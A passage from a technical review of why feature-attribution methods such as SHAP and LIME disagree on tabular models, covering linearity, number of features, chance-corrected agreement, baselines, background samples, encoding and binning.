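### Simplifying a model on the same data

If linear models make methods agree, making a neural network more linear should help. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues tested this with networks of three hidden layers. Their main proposal was to train a network so that two attribution methods agree, which also made the network more linear. To test whether linearity was enough, they trained other networks with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They measured linearity by choosing planes that each pass through three real data points,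 fitting a linear regression to the network's output on each plane, and averaging the errors.

On electricity price data, weight decay reduced these errors about as much as training for agreement did, but it hardly improved agreement between the methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis that linearity alone produces consistent explanations.

That conclusion fits the theory, since a gradient and a SHAP value can rank features in opposite orders even on a linear model. But the experiment may overstate the case. Weight decay tends to shrink a network's outputs, and the average error with them, so the networks could have become flatter without becoming much closer to linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues also note that XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, already shows strong agreement on many tabular datasets, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule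 linking complexity to agreement.

More recently, in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) predicted malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features with three models, then trained a more restricted version of each on the same data. They measured how stable the SHAP scores were when they added small amounts of noise to a row, on a scale where 1 means no change.

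| Model | Original | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.902 | 0.923 |
| XGBoost | 0.978 | 0.958 |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.748 |

The effect was small, and it was reversed for XGBoost. The restricted forest had shallower trees but five times as many of them, so whether it was simpler depends on whether one counts depth or number of trees. The neural network gained the most, but its test AUC, a measure of how well a model separates the classes, fell from 0.999 to 0.888. The dataset has only 253 records, and the audit covered 30 of them. Sensitivity to input noise is also not the same as agreement across methods.

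The two 2026 studies discussed earlier compared SHAP with LIME for several models on the same data. They found the least agreement for logistic regression and for a single decision tree. The decision tree result is less surprising after the exclusive-or example, because even though a single tree is easy to draw, any path that splits on different features can encode an interaction.

### What giving up interactions costs

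An additive model can't learn exclusive-or. Its best prediction is 0.5 for every row, which is no better than ignoring both features. Similarly, models with interactions were clearly more accurate on one of the puzzle datasets in Gosiewska and Biecek's benchmark. All 100 explanations of the depth-three trees and the random forest on that dataset contained at least one interaction.

Most real tables are less extreme, and according to older advice, simple models predict almost as well as complex ones. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work in which simple models often had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) stated that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data.

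For linear models, later benchmarks contradict this. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess. Tuned linear models scored 919, and LightGBM, another version of boosted trees, scored 1,532. The usual Elo formula predicts from that gap that LightGBM beats tuned linear models on about 97 per cent of datasets. The November 2026 leaderboards in *TabAbax* still place tuned linear models just below an untuned random forest, and newer pretrained models lead the regression table.

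But an additive model doesn't have to be linear. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns a flexible curve for each feature and adds the curves up. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On the 137 regression datasets, the EBM ranked first and the linear models were near the bottom. The gap depended on how nonlinear the data were. When one feature was strongly correlated with the outcome, all methods did about equally well. On the 79 classification datasets, the EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped too much to give a stable order.

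The benchmark shows how much accuracy linear models lose compared with other interpretable models. It included no random forests, boosted-tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks, so it can't show how the EBM's accuracy compares with theirs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM's accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate but remain competitive on small tables.

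EBMs can also include interactions between pairs of features, which is a drawback for anyone who chooses an EBM for the sake of agreement. An earlier study found that a rival method often beat the EBM, and Billa and colleagues attribute this to the study setting the EBM's number of interactions to zero. If they are right, some of the EBM's accuracy comes from the interaction terms, over which attribution methods disagree.

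*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) fitted neural additive models, which are sums of small networks, to one bicycle rental dataset and allowed interactions among two, three or four features. Going from pairs to triples raised accuracy only from 0.916 to 0.918, while the average time to compute an explanation with a mathematical guarantee rose from about four minutes to fifteen. Four-way interactions raised accuracy to 0.930, but only 32 per cent of rows got a usable explanation within an hour.

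This trade-off can't be inferred from the number of rows or columns. *General Pitfalls* still offers the most practical suggestion, which is to start with a simple model, move to an additive one, and measure the gain from each increase in complexity.

### Explanations where they are least needed

If attribution works best on additive models, it may be most reliable where it is least useful. Ulrike von Luxburg made this objection in a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. According to Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog who reported on the talk, the guarantees hold in simple settings where people hardly need explanations, and offer little for deep networks with many features. She compares this with clustering, where researchers could only prove that an algorithm worked under assumptions so strong that anyone could see the clusters by looking at the data.

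The theory behind the talk is in Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. They extend SHAP to score groups of up to n features as well as single features, and prove that the result exactly recovers a model if none of its interactions involves more than n features. Ordinary SHAP is the case n = 1. The explanation quickly becomes long as n grows. For the twenty features of German Credit, n = 4 already means 6,195 scores, and a random forest that they trained to predict income relied on interactions of very high order. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves that SHAP succeeds on every model in a class only if none of those models has interactions.

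A common argument is that an additive model needs no separate explanation because a person can read it directly. An EBM's prediction is a sum of contributions, one from each curve, so plotting the curves shows everything the model does. *Interpretable Machine Learning* concludes from this that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models wherever possible.

Someone who gives this reply accepts most of the objection but draws a different conclusion from it. The reply is convincing for a lender who is still choosing a model and finds that an EBM predicts about as well as the alternatives, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a random forest already in use. The auditor can either report the strongest interactions as separate items, as Gosiewska and Biecek do, or use regional explanations.

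Additivity also lets a reader use a SHAP plot for age to see how the prediction would change if the person were older. People often read SHAP plots this way, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that the reading is valid only for additive models, because in other models changing one feature also changes the scores of the others. In the exclusive-or example, changing the first feature from 1 to 0 moves its own SHAP value from 0.25 to −0.25, which suggests that the output falls by 0.5. The output actually falls by 1, because the other feature's SHAP value also falls by 0.5 even though that feature hasn't changed.

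## Do fewer features or simpler datasets produce agreement?

Keeping the number of features small may help attribution methods agree, because a table with few columns has few pairs of features that could be correlated or interact. However, much of the evidence for this compares agreement scores from tables with different numbers of columns, and those scores would differ even if every method ranked the features at random.

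### Agreement by chance

For random rankings of d features, the expected feature agreement is k/d and the expected rank agreement is 1/d for every k. The table shows how quickly both fall for k = 5 as features are added.

| Number of features | Feature agreement by chance | Rank agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (COMPAS) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 20 (German Credit) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 113 (storm forecasts, discussed below) | 0.04 | 0.01 |

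This distorts Krishna and colleagues' comparison, which found less rank agreement on German Credit than on COMPAS. They looked at the top quarter of features in each dataset, which keeps k/d roughly constant, but chance-level rank agreement is still almost three times as high on COMPAS. The same problem affects any study that removes features and counts the overlap before and after, such as the experiments on network attacks.

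Researchers who study feature selection have a standard correction. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index based on the number of features r that two top-k lists share:

corrected overlap = (r × d − k²) / [k × (d − k)]

Kuncheva's index equals 1 for identical lists, averages 0 for random ones, and is negative when two lists share fewer features than expected by chance. According to *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021), Kuncheva counts values above 0.5 as high stability. Two methods that share four of their top five features score 0.73 if there are twenty features but only 0.30 if there are seven. Rank agreement needs a similar correction: subtract 1/d and divide by 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of features.

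Correcting for the number of features can reverse a comparison between datasets. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, studied models of severe weather and road temperature. On average, two methods shared six of their top ten features but gave only two or three of them the same rank. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* reports a higher overlap on Adult Census, a dataset for predicting whether a person's income is high, where most pairs of methods shared 90 per cent of their top ten. But that version of the data has only 11 features, so any two top tens must share at least nine, and 90 per cent is the lowest overlap possible.

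| Comparison | Features | Shared in top ten | Expected by chance | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census, most pairs of methods | 11 | 9 | 9.1 | −0.10 |
| Credit-risk audit, SHAP and LIME | 17 | 8 | 5.9 | 0.51 |
| German Credit, SHAP and LIME | 23 | 6 | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| Weather models, average pair of methods | 113 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

The last row is approximate because the average of six also includes the road data, which have 30 features. With 30 features, the corrected overlap would be 0.40.

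### Rank correlation has its own problems

Two random rankings have an average rank correlation of 0 whatever the number of features, but the correlation varies more when there are fewer features. Its standard deviation is 1/√(d − 1) for d features, which is 0.71 for three features and 0.13 for sixty. With three features, one random pair of rankings in three is either identical or exactly reversed.

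An early study of whether simpler datasets produce agreement is *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* (2021), by Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues. They trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of 41 datasets and ranked the features with six tools, including SHAP. Using 15 properties, such as the number of features, the number of rows and the balance between classes, they sorted the datasets into 21 more complex ones and 17 simpler ones, and set the other three aside. In the complex group, most correlations between the tools were low. In the simple group, they varied widely, with strong positive and strong negative values. The researchers concluded that simple datasets lead to similar explanations.

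Strong negative correlations are not agreement, though. Random rankings of a few features would produce correlations spread widely around zero, so chance could account for a good part of the pattern if the simple datasets really had fewer features. The paper says they did, but its published lists contradict this. The "simple" list includes Sonar, with 60 features, and Spambase, with 57, while the "complex" list includes Haberman, with three, so it's hard to be sure which datasets had the higher agreement. The paper also reports finding no direct relationship between the number of features and the correlations.

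Wide tables cause the opposite problem, because they often contain many columns that the model barely uses. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on the five features that matter, and estimation error puts the rest in random order. With 15 other features, the expected rank correlation over all 20 is 0.58. With 95 others, the expected correlation over all 100 falls to 0.14, even though the methods still agree perfectly on the five that matter.

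### Heart Disease against Adult Census

The widest gap in agreement between a small dataset and a large one comes from Minyeong Kim, who compared SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and a related method on three datasets with four types of model. The rank correlation between SHAP and LIME ranged from 0.92 on Heart Disease (270 rows) to −0.47 on Adult Census (48,842 rows). Kim describes the first as low-dimensional and the second as high-dimensional.

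The original Heart Disease table has 13 features and the Adult Census table has 14. Adult Census becomes high-dimensional, with roughly a hundred columns, only when each category, such as an occupation or country of birth, has its own column. If the extra columns explain the difference in results between the two datasets, the result partly reflects how the data were encoded.

More noise can't explain the negative correlation either, because random error in LIME's scores pulls a correlation towards zero, not below it. Something must have made the two methods rank features in systematically different ways. Rare categories are one possible cause, for the same reason as home ownership in the credit-risk audit. Splitting categories into columns creates many columns that equal 1 for very few people, and LIME could rank these high and SHAP low.

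LIME was also unstable in the high-dimensional setting. Its top three features in repeated runs had a Jaccard similarity (shared features divided by all features in either list) of 0.52, about the score when two of the three match. SHAP's ranks varied little on all three datasets, and their correlation with partial dependence stayed between 0.55 and 0.90, so a large dataset did not make every pair of methods disagree. The conflict on Adult Census seems to come more from LIME than from the size of the data.

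### More features make estimates harder

LIME is likely to struggle with wide tables because its regression has to estimate one coefficient per feature from a fixed number of artificial rows, and those rows tend to lie further from the row being explained as features are added. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer SHAP. In tests on data with known correct explanations, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) found that the quality of five methods fell as the number of features rose, especially for LIME. In these tests, feature correlation affected quality more than the choice of method did.

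Kernel SHAP has a similar difficulty, since 2,000 samples are ample for COMPAS but cover less than 0.2 per cent of the possible subsets of German Credit's twenty features. This fits the earlier comparison on datasets with up to 128 features, where LIME and Kernel SHAP were the methods that agreed less with the others on the datasets with the most features. More computation reduces this kind of disagreement without removing any features.

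*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent benchmark, covering 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. It tests LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean. It scores each explanation for faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, and complexity (how evenly the explanation spreads importance across the features), but it doesn't measure agreement between the methods.

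Pereira and colleagues conclude that dataset complexity and the distributions of the features seem to be the main influences on explanation quality. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of datasets suggests, because the only property of the data they correlated with the scores was the number of features, and most of the correlations were weak to moderate. The strongest, 0.71, was with the complexity of the explanation. That score is an entropy whose maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features, or 1.4 for four features and 7.5 for 1,776. It would therefore rise with the number of features even if the methods spread importance just as evenly in every dataset. Dividing each score by its maximum would have removed this effect.

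The benchmark also used 200 samples per explanation for LIME and Kernel SHAP on every dataset. With 1,776 features, a regression on 200 samples has far more unknowns than data points. This may be why Kernel SHAP's scores changed so much when the researchers changed the input slightly. The average change was 0.9 to 1.5 across groups of models with similar accuracy, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for LIME.

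Pereira and colleagues found LIME robust when they altered the input, while Kim found it unstable when repeated on the same data. These tests measure different things, so the findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Pereira and colleagues' version of LIME was also not very faithful to the model, so there was little reason for its explanations to change when the input did. On rows that every model predicted correctly, its average faithfulness ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

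### Removing features from weather models

Studies that compare datasets can't rule out the effects of other differences between them. Flora and colleagues avoided this problem in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2* (2022) by removing features from the same data and training new models. Three logistic regressions predicted whether a storm would bring a tornado, severe hail or severe wind, and a random forest predicted whether a road would freeze. The researchers dropped correlated features by hand, then discarded more with a penalised regression. This cut the storm data from 113 features to about 30 or fewer and the road data from 30 to 11, with little loss of accuracy.

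They then measured how much the rank of each leading feature varied across nine or ten attribution methods. This spread fell about tenfold for the hail model, from 30.1 to 2.8, and two- to threefold for the other three models.

Part of the fall comes from the shorter list, as Flora and colleagues acknowledge. If every method kept its features in the same relative positions, going from 113 positions to 30 would shrink the gaps between ranks almost fourfold, and going from 30 to 11 almost threefold. Shorter lists could therefore explain the two- to threefold falls, but not all of the tenfold fall for hail.

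In the hail model, methods disagreed about a radar measure, the maximum reflectivity between three and five kilometres up. Its median rank was first, tied with another feature, but some methods ranked it among the worst. The disagreement arose because the measure was strongly correlated with better predictors of hail, such as updraft speed, and the model had learned to use it in the opposite direction to compensate for them. Permuting this feature alone disrupted that compensation and made it look essential. Other methods started with every feature permuted and restored them one at a time, and the feature added little on its own. Carefully removing it resolved the disagreement, and the new model predicted about as well.

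Interactions may also have contributed. For hail and tornadoes, the share of the predictions that the features' separate effects could not reproduce fell by about 0.2. Flora and colleagues suggest that the original models had learned spurious interactions from noise. But both models were logistic regressions, so the interactions more likely came from explaining probabilities instead of log-odds.

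Lower disagreement did not mean better faithfulness scores. Flora and colleagues trained new models on 5,000 random subsets of the features and checked whether subsets with higher total importance predicted better. After they had removed features, this relationship was generally weaker and varied more between methods. They explain that a few features had provided most of the predictive power in the original data, so any method could easily separate strong features from weak ones, while the remaining features were closer in strength. Because the test uses new models, it only indirectly checks whether the importance scores describe the original model.

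Choosing better methods also reduced disagreement without removing anything from the hail data. The rank spread among the three methods that did best on this test was a fifth of the average for three methods chosen at random. On the road data, where the methods mostly agreed already, choosing the best three made no difference.

### Two features are enough to disagree

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* instead keeps the number of features at two. Its 24 artificial datasets combine two rules for the outcome with four levels of correlation and three levels of noise. One rule, exclusive-or, depends on both features, while the other, NOT, reverses the first feature and ignores the second. The study uses six methods to explain small trees: LIME, another local surrogate model, three versions of SHAP, and tree interpreter, which adds up the changes in the prediction along a row's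 path through a tree.

The methods disagreed even with two features, and they disagreed more under exclusive-or than under NOT. The average distance between one method's scores and the others' ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 under exclusive-or and from 0.14 to 0.25 under NOT, and it was lower under NOT for all six methods. The two sets of data had the same number of features, the same correlations and the same noise levels, so this is better evidence that interactions matter than a comparison between real datasets. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of interactions, because NOT also leaves only one relevant feature.

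Correlation made SHAP's scores for the second feature larger and less stable under exclusive-or, while noise affected tree interpreter the most. LIME and the other surrogate changed least, but they gave too much importance to the feature that has no effect on NOT. Some of the noisy cases are of little use for judging attribution, because flipping half the labels left nothing to learn and the models' accuracy was close to that of guessing.

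The study also found SHAP the least consistent with the correct scores, but this result depends on how the study defines those scores. Under NOT without noise, it sets the ignored feature's correct score equal to that feature's correlation with the other one. With a correlation of 0.9, a marginal SHAP score of zero for the ignored feature would count as wrong, even though changing that feature never changes the output.

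### Separating the causes

In real tables, extra features tend to add correlations and interactions, which can cause attribution methods to disagree. Seven features form 21 pairs, twenty form 190, and 113 form 6,328, and any pair may be correlated or interact. The number of features alone does not affect exact scores. Adding a column that the model ignores leaves every marginal SHAP value unchanged, and the guarantee for additive models holds for any number of features.

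Adding a single correlated feature can change a ranking more than adding many irrelevant ones. Kim added one artificial feature to the Heart Disease dataset, with a correlation of 0.9 to an existing feature, and SHAP's top feature fell to seventh. If the top feature lost about half its score to the new one, several other features must have had scores not far below its original score. The experiment tested only SHAP, so it doesn't show whether LIME's ranking would have changed in the same way.

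The effect of sample size is harder to isolate, because Adult Census has about 180 times as many rows as Heart Disease. The number of training rows influences which model the training produces, but for a fixed model and exact scores, it doesn't affect whether two methods agree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* includes two datasets with eight features each, one on diabetes with 392 rows and one on income with 45,960. Across its four datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more on the small datasets, while drawing a new background sample changed them more on the large ones. A small dataset can therefore have fairly repeatable explanations for any one model and still give a different explanation after retraining.

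## How much do settings and data encoding change the output?

Two analysts can run SHAP on the same model for the same loan applicant and report different reasons for the decision. The software may have drawn different random samples, or the analysts may have chosen different settings. More computation shrinks the differences due to random sampling, but it can't remove those due to a different baseline or encoding, which change what the scores measure.

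### Random sampling in LIME and Kernel SHAP

LIME fits its regression to new artificial rows on every run, so its explanation of the same prediction can change. *S-LIME* (2021) shows this on breast cancer data, where repeated explanations of one prediction selected different features. Each run used 1,000 artificial rows and selected five features with LASSO, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The penalty adds to the instability because a small change in the rows can remove a feature from the explanation. According to *Green LIME* (2025), a feature can also have a positive effect in one run and a negative effect in another.

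*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as it generates more artificial rows (the default is 5,000). These values still depend on LIME's other settings, so two analysts who choose different settings could get different explanations no matter how many rows they use.

Kernel SHAP samples subsets of features instead of rows. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) found that the variance of its scores is inversely proportional to the number of subsets, so using four times as many halves the typical error. They proved this for a modified version and confirmed it experimentally for the original. They also suggest sampling subsets in pairs, with the second containing exactly the features missing from the first. On four datasets, pairing reduced the number of subsets needed about ninefold on average.

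### LIME's neighbourhood and bins

By default, LIME's software for tables divides each numeric feature into four bins with equal numbers of rows. The regression then uses only whether an artificial row falls in the same bin as the row being explained. If the two rows are in different bins for m features, the artificial row has the weight

exp(−m / 2ν²)

where ν is the kernel width. The default width is √(0.75d) for d features, so a row that differs in every feature still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51. With these defaults, LIME's explanation is barely local.

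A narrower width makes the explanation more local but less stable. With 20 features, a typical artificial row differs in 15 of them, and at a width of 1 its weight is only 0.0006. A few unusually close rows then dominate the regression, and these rows change from run to run. *GLIME* (2023) traces LIME's instability on images to the same cause. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that as the width grows, repeated runs agree more but the linear fit gets worse. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) points out that no criterion for choosing the width is widely accepted.

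The width of the neighbourhood matters most where the model's output changes quickly. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) gives an example in which a single feature determines the class. Narrow and wide neighbourhoods gave similar attributions far from the class boundaries but very different ones close to a boundary.

The bins can matter even for a linear model. Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas imply that, for an additive model, a feature's coefficient is its average contribution in the applicant's bin minus its average contribution in the other bins. For example, suppose the lender's score rises by 0.02 for each thousand of income, and incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 thousand.

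| Applicant's income | Number of bins | Average income in own bin | Average in other bins | LIME's income score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | −0.33 |
| 51 | 4 | 62.5 | 45.8 | +0.33 |
| 45 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Two applicants with almost the same income get opposite explanations because a bin boundary separates them. Changing the number of bins from four to five makes the first applicant's income seem irrelevant. Generating more artificial rows would only make these estimates more precise.

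If the user switches the binning off, LIME returns a slope per standard deviation of the feature. For these incomes the slope is about 0.58, which corresponds to the lender's 0.02 per thousand. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that binning breaks the obvious link between LIME and the gradient. Two studies that compare SHAP with "LIME" may therefore be testing different quantities. Binning also adds some noise because the software must pick a random value within each bin before querying the model, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) explains.

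### A different baseline, a different ranking

On the lender's linear model, integrated gradients and SHAP with a single background row both multiply each weight (0.02 and −0.3) by the feature's value minus its baseline value. Here are the refused applicant's attribution scores under four baselines, given an income of 40 and two missed payments.

| Baseline | Income and missed payments | Income score | Missed payments score | Ranked first |
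|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 50 and 1 | −0.20 | −0.30 | Missed payments |
| Typical accepted applicant | 80 and 0 | −0.80 | −0.60 | Income |
| Same income, no missed payments | 40 and 0 | 0 | −0.60 | Missed payments |
| All zeros | 0 and 0 | +0.80 | −0.60 | Income |

All four rows are exact, and each explains a different gap. An applicant who wants to know why the lender accepts other people needs the second row, where income matters more. Someone who can't change their income may find the third row more useful.

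### The background sample in SHAP

SHAP usually averages over many baselines, the rows of its background sample. On a linear model, only the average of those rows matters. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation is about 29, so the average of 100 random rows is typically off by about 2.9. That shifts the applicant's income score by about 0.06, enough to reorder features whose scores are close.

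*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, from January 2026, measures how often such shifts change the explanation. It covers four datasets and five types of model, from a decision tree to an FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. For each test row, the researchers ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same trained model and compared all ten pairs of runs. Each run used a new background of 100 rows, a common size in official SHAP tutorials.

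The transformer had the least stable explanations. On three of the datasets, its top three features differed in 24 to 30 per cent of pairs. On Give Me Some Credit, which has ten features and 45,000 borrowers, they differed in 49 per cent. The top feature differed in 4 per cent of pairs on German Credit and 6 per cent on the diabetes data, but in 43 per cent on Give Me Some Credit. The scores changed very little, so a lot of the reordering was probably among features with similar scores.

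Larger backgrounds made the results more consistent. With 1,600 rows instead of 100, the share of pairs with different top threes on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49 to 19 per cent. Using all 313 training rows of the diabetes data reduced the disagreement to about zero. On German Credit, however, 9 to 13 per cent of pairs still differed for the neural networks with the full background. A full background can't remove the error from sampling subsets of features, and the software evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets of the 16 features in that version of the data.

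*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recommends using as large a background as possible, perhaps the whole training set. The main obstacle is computing time, because the number of model queries grows in proportion to the number of background rows. In the January study, explaining the predictions for the 9,000 test borrowers once with 100 background rows took about a day on one graphics processor.

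### Compressing the background with k-means

Using k-means steadies the results with less computation. It groups similar rows into clusters and represents each cluster by its average row, which SHAP weights by the cluster's size. In the January study, this made repeated runs agree much more closely because the clusters changed little between runs.

But the k-means explanations often differed from those based on all the training rows. On Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90 per cent of them had a different top three. For the decision tree, the figure was 89 per cent with k-means backgrounds and 6 per cent with random ones. The decision tree gives the cleaner comparison because some of the neural networks' outputs changed slightly between the two sets of runs.

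Averaging rows before querying the model causes this shift. Suppose a model adds 1 to the score when income exceeds 60. It adds 0.5 on average for two background applicants with incomes of 30 and 70, but 0 for a single applicant with their average income of 50. The two results would match for a linear model. K-means can therefore make attributions identical across runs while measuring them against a baseline the analyst didn't intend.

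### Confident predictions can have unstable explanations

Explanations can vary even when the model is confident. In the January study, explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions (probability between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1), but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the reverse was true for several types of model. The researchers suggest that when all the attribution scores are small, the gaps between them are small too, so a little noise can reorder them.

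One German Credit applicant had a 94 per cent predicted probability of being a bad risk. The top three reasons were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another. This case is extreme. For the median applicant, three features each reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. An applicant who receives one of these explanations cannot tell how much it would change in another run.

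### Scaling and encoding

Neural networks usually receive scaled features, and the scaling determines what a baseline of zero means. Z-scoring subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a baseline of zero represents the average applicant. Max-abs scaling only divides by the largest absolute value, so a zero for income still means no income.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used a simulation to test how data scaling affects attributions. They generated data with twelve equally strong features, trained networks on differently scaled versions, and repeated each setting 200 times. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test rows.

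With z-scored features, most methods tracked the true effects closely. Without scaling, or with max-abs scaling, methods with a zero baseline did worse as the effects became less linear. Using the feature means as the baseline largely fixed this. Label encoding, which assigns arbitrary whole numbers to categories, caused similar problems. One-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, worked well. Plain gradients tracked the effects poorly under every scaling, as expected for a method that measures slopes.

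Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement, but their simulation had no correlated features or interactions, so it couldn't show how much those contribute. Their measure also ignores constant shifts. Adding 1 to every applicant's attribution score for income wouldn't change its correlation with the truth, but could make income the top-ranked feature for everyone. Two methods could therefore both have high correlations in this simulation and still rank features differently for the same person.

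One-hot encoding can change a ranking by splitting a feature's score across columns. Suppose half the applicants rent and half own their homes, and a linear model subtracts 0.2 for renting and adds 0.2 for owning. For a renter, SHAP gives −0.1 to each column. A second model could make identical predictions with one housing column, subtracting 0.4 for renting and adding 0.2 to the constant. That column would score −0.2 for the same renter. If missed payments score −0.15, they rank above either housing column in the first model but below the housing column in the second.

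Masking one-hot columns separately can also create applicants with two occupations or none. The usual remedy is to treat the encoding as part of the model and compute attributions for the original columns. Patel did this with 12 columns of Adult Census in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). Otherwise, occupation alone would have received 15 scores.

### Binning age in the Adult data

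Patel's main experiment tested binning a numeric feature, another common encoding choice. Patel trained a random forest to predict high income, froze it, and then replaced each person's age in the input with the midpoint of an age bin. The six binning schemes used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. Patel explained the forest's predictions for the same 120 people under each scheme and with their exact ages. Patel also repeated the exact-age explanations with new random seeds to measure how much the scores moved when nothing else changed.

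| Result | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes in which the age score moved more than the noise | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Median movement, as a multiple of the noise | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
| Median rank correlation between two runs with exact ages | 0.997 | 0.944 |
| Lowest median rank correlation between binned and exact ages | 0.979 | 0.986 |

The forest's predictions hardly changed. Its AUC never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of the 120 people. Yet, depending on the scheme, 45 to 94 per cent of the 120 kept the same predicted class but had a SHAP age score that moved well beyond the noise. The typical person's top three features didn't change under any scheme, so someone reading only that shortlist would have noticed nothing. Comparing the size of age's effect with that of occupation, however, could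 have led to a different conclusion.

SHAP's larger response may not be a defect, because binning changed the ages the forest received. With three bins of equal width, every age under about 41 became 29. Patel proves that Kernel SHAP's scores here are exactly those for the unchanged forest with binned ages in both the explained row and the background.

LIME's smaller response doesn't clearly show that it is robust either. Its run-to-run noise was almost seven times SHAP's on the raw scale, which could hide an effect. Fitting a straight line across several bins may also smooth out the steps between them. Patel had switched off LIME's own binning, which would otherwise have binned age even in the control condition.

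LIME's measure of fit, the median local R², stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under every scheme, so it did not reveal the change under the coarsest one, where LIME's age score moved by three times the noise. Local R² is the share of the forest's nearby variation that the linear fit reproduces. Because it covers all twelve features together, it can stay almost constant while one coefficient changes. Turning LIME's own binning back on raised the median R² to about 0.62, so an analyst who chose settings by fit would have preferred an explanation of different quantities.

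Patel writes that Hwang and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that binning can change SHAP's importance scores even when the classifier stays the same. They warned that someone could use binning to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

### How far can a small input change move the scores?

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived an upper limit for methods that mask features. For SHAP and leave-one-out with baseline or marginal masking,

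change in scores ≤ 2√d × L × change in input

Both changes are measured as straight-line distances, d is the number of features, and L is the model's steepest slope. For German Credit's twenty features, 2√d is about 9. With conditional masking, L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute value a prediction can take and M measures how quickly the distribution of the masked features changes as the known features change. Strong correlations between features can make M large, which weakens the guarantee.

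The limit doesn't apply to Patel's experiment because a random forest's output jumps at its thresholds, so it has no finite L. Training can lower a neural network's L. On wine quality data, Lin and colleagues found that Shapley values changed less under input perturbations when networks were trained with more weight decay. They also prove a similar limit for small changes to the model, such as those from retraining. Neither limit covers a change of baseline.

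### Which differences does more computation remove?

| Source of the difference | Does more computation remove it? |
|---|---|
| Random choice of subsets or artificial rows | Yes |
| Random choice of background rows | Yes, as the sample approaches the full dataset |
| Population that the background represents | No |
| K-means with a fixed number of clusters | No |
| Baseline | No |
| LIME's width and bins | No |
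| Scaling and encoding | No |

For Kernel SHAP, Covert and Lee propose sampling subsets until the largest standard deviation of any score is below about 1 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Their method can also forecast the number of subsets needed. If the largest standard deviation is 4 per cent of the gap after 2,000 subsets, reaching 1 per cent takes 16 times as many, or 32,000.

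This rule covers only the sampling of subsets. On Give Me Some Credit, the software had enough budget to evaluate all 1,024 subsets, so each run had effectively converged for its own background. The transformer's top three still differed in half the pairs of runs. A convergence check therefore has to vary the background as well:

1. Choose the baseline or background population, the encoding, and LIME's width and bins to suit the question, and keep them fixed.
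2. Run the explanation at least five times with new random seeds, drawing a new background each time.
3. Use four times as many background rows and subsets, or artificial rows for LIME, and repeat. The spread between runs should fall by about half or more.
4. Stop when the features that the reader will see keep their places, and report any that still swap as tied.

If two analysts both pass this check and still disagree, they should compare their settings, because further runs won't bring their results together.

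## Do equally accurate models receive the same attributions?

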